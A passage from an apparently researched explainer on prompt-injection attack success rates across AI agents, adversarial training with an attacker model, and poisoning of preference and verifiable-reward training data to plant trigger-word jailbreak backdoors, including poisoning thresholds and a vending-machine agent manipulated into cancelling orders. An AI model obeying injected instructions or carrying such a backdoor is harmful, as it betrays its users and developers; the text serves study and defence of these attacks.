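| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| Astra card, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

Only comparisons between models in the same group are safe. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in two groups with different rates, so either the attacks or the tested version of the model must have changed. Astra was tested with safeguards enabled, on 1,810 attacks covering coding, tool use and computer use.

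Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test included. But in the coding and computer-use tests, it refused malicious requests from its users less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Resisting injection is different from refusing harmful requests, because an agent that complies with a harmful request is doing what its user wants.

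Attack success also depends heavily on the setting. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, though safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1%. Graphical interfaces were still a weak point in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers, but was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly because of graphical computer use.

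Safeguards outside the model can also make a large difference. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's own browser software across 129 scenarios. This result doesn't cover agents that other companies build on the same model without those safeguards.

A public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) gives some independent evidence. Its 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The task was easier because participants could see the whole conversation, but harder because they had to conceal the attack. Robustness depended more on the model family and training method than on capability.

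Testing against a fixed set of attacks can understate the danger, as it does with robots. *IterInject* (2026) used feedback to refine each attack, which raised success rates on one benchmark from near zero to between 33% and 90%, depending on the model.

None of these attack success rates measures whether the agent finished the user's task, so an agent that shut down at the first suspicious sentence could get the best possible score, 0%, on all of them.

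### Training against both intents

OpenAI tries to avoid this problem by training models against an attacker called GPT-Red, described in Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). GPT-Red and several defending models learn together by reinforcement learning: GPT-Red earns reward when it makes a defender fail, and the defenders earn reward for both resisting the attack and finishing their original task. This resembles the alternating training of robots in ATLA, except that the defenders' reward covers both intents.

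GPT-Red achieved its goals in 84% of a set of scenarios against GPT-5.1, an older model. It also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in simulation, it got the agent to cut an item's price to $0.50, list an expensive new item for $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. These are all coercion, and they would also reduce the machine's profits.

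The training seems to have worked well against attacks of the same kind. On OpenAI's automated tests of indirect injection, robustness rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. On Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate fell by a factor of only about three. The two tests count success differently, so these factors aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to give the external test more weight. OpenAI also reported that the earlier training round for GPT-5.6 Sol left its capability and over-refusal scores unchanged.

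### Poisoned human feedback

Prompt injection affects a finished model. An attacker can also corrupt the human preferences from which a model learns, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, describe four stages:

1. Developers train the model on example conversations.
2. The model writes two answers to each prompt p, and a person picks the better one.
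3. A second network, the reward model r, learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula that RAT uses to learn from clips of robots.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to write answers x with high scores, while a penalty keeps it close to the model π₀ from the first stage. In simplified form, it maximises E[r(p, x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The attacker is one of the people comparing answers in stage 2. They write harmful requests, add a secret trigger word, and label the more harmful answer as better. They want to plant a backdoor that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request containing the trigger and behave safely otherwise.

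Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering a public dataset of human preferences. The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters gave the harmless answer the higher score:

| Share of data poisoned | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, corrupted the reward model, and its accuracy without the trigger did not reveal the corruption. The language model itself was harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared in the finished model only when the attacker poisoned about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations, though 3% was enough if the reinforcement learning stage ran twice as long or the attacker concentrated on a single harmful topic.

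One reason is that the attacker has no direct control over stage 4, where the model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. The attacker therefore can't supply a harmful answer for the model to copy. The experiment also depended on the developers reusing the same prompts in stages 3 and 4 and on nobody checking the labels, both of which favoured the attacker. The attacked models were LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards.

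Whether this attack counts as degradation or coercion depends on whose return is measured. The attacker wants the reward model to reverse its ranking of harmless and harmful answers when the trigger is present, which is close to R† = −R. The finished model then performs badly by the developer's standard, and Rando and Tramèr measure the attack's success by how low an unpoisoned reward model scores the answers. But the person who typed the trigger gets the help they asked for, so by their standard the same change in behaviour is successful coercion.

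Other attacks on preference data have more specific aims. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, which makes a model write unusually long answers when the input contains a trigger. *GREAT* (2025) studies backdoors activated by a class of emotional language, including triggers that never appeared in training. Removing one trigger phrase would therefore not necessarily remove the backdoor.

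### How much poisoned data is enough?

The threshold varies across later work. *SAFER* (2025) cites a finding by Pathmanathan and colleagues that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a harmful backdoor through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning stage, so the attacker avoids the step that made RLHF harder to poison.

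*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a weaker result with DPO, even with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. The trigger was any prompt about AI, and the attacker wanted the model to express a negative opinion of AI without being asked. The models learned to prefer the poisoned answers but only sometimes produced such answers to new prompts.

This can happen because DPO trains on the relative probability of two answers:

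m(p) = log π(x_chosen | p) − log π(x_rejected | p)

If the poisoned answer has a probability of 0.0002 and the ordinary one 0.0001, m is positive, so the model has learned the attacker's preference. But it will still write something else almost every time, so a test that checks only preferences would overstate the attacker's control, much as the poisoned reward models did in Rando and Tramèr's experiment.

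Some newer training methods replace human preferences with a program that checks whether an answer is right, for example in mathematics or coding. This leaves no preference labels to corrupt, but *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) found that a small amount of poisoned training data could still plant a trigger that made the model bypass its safety training.
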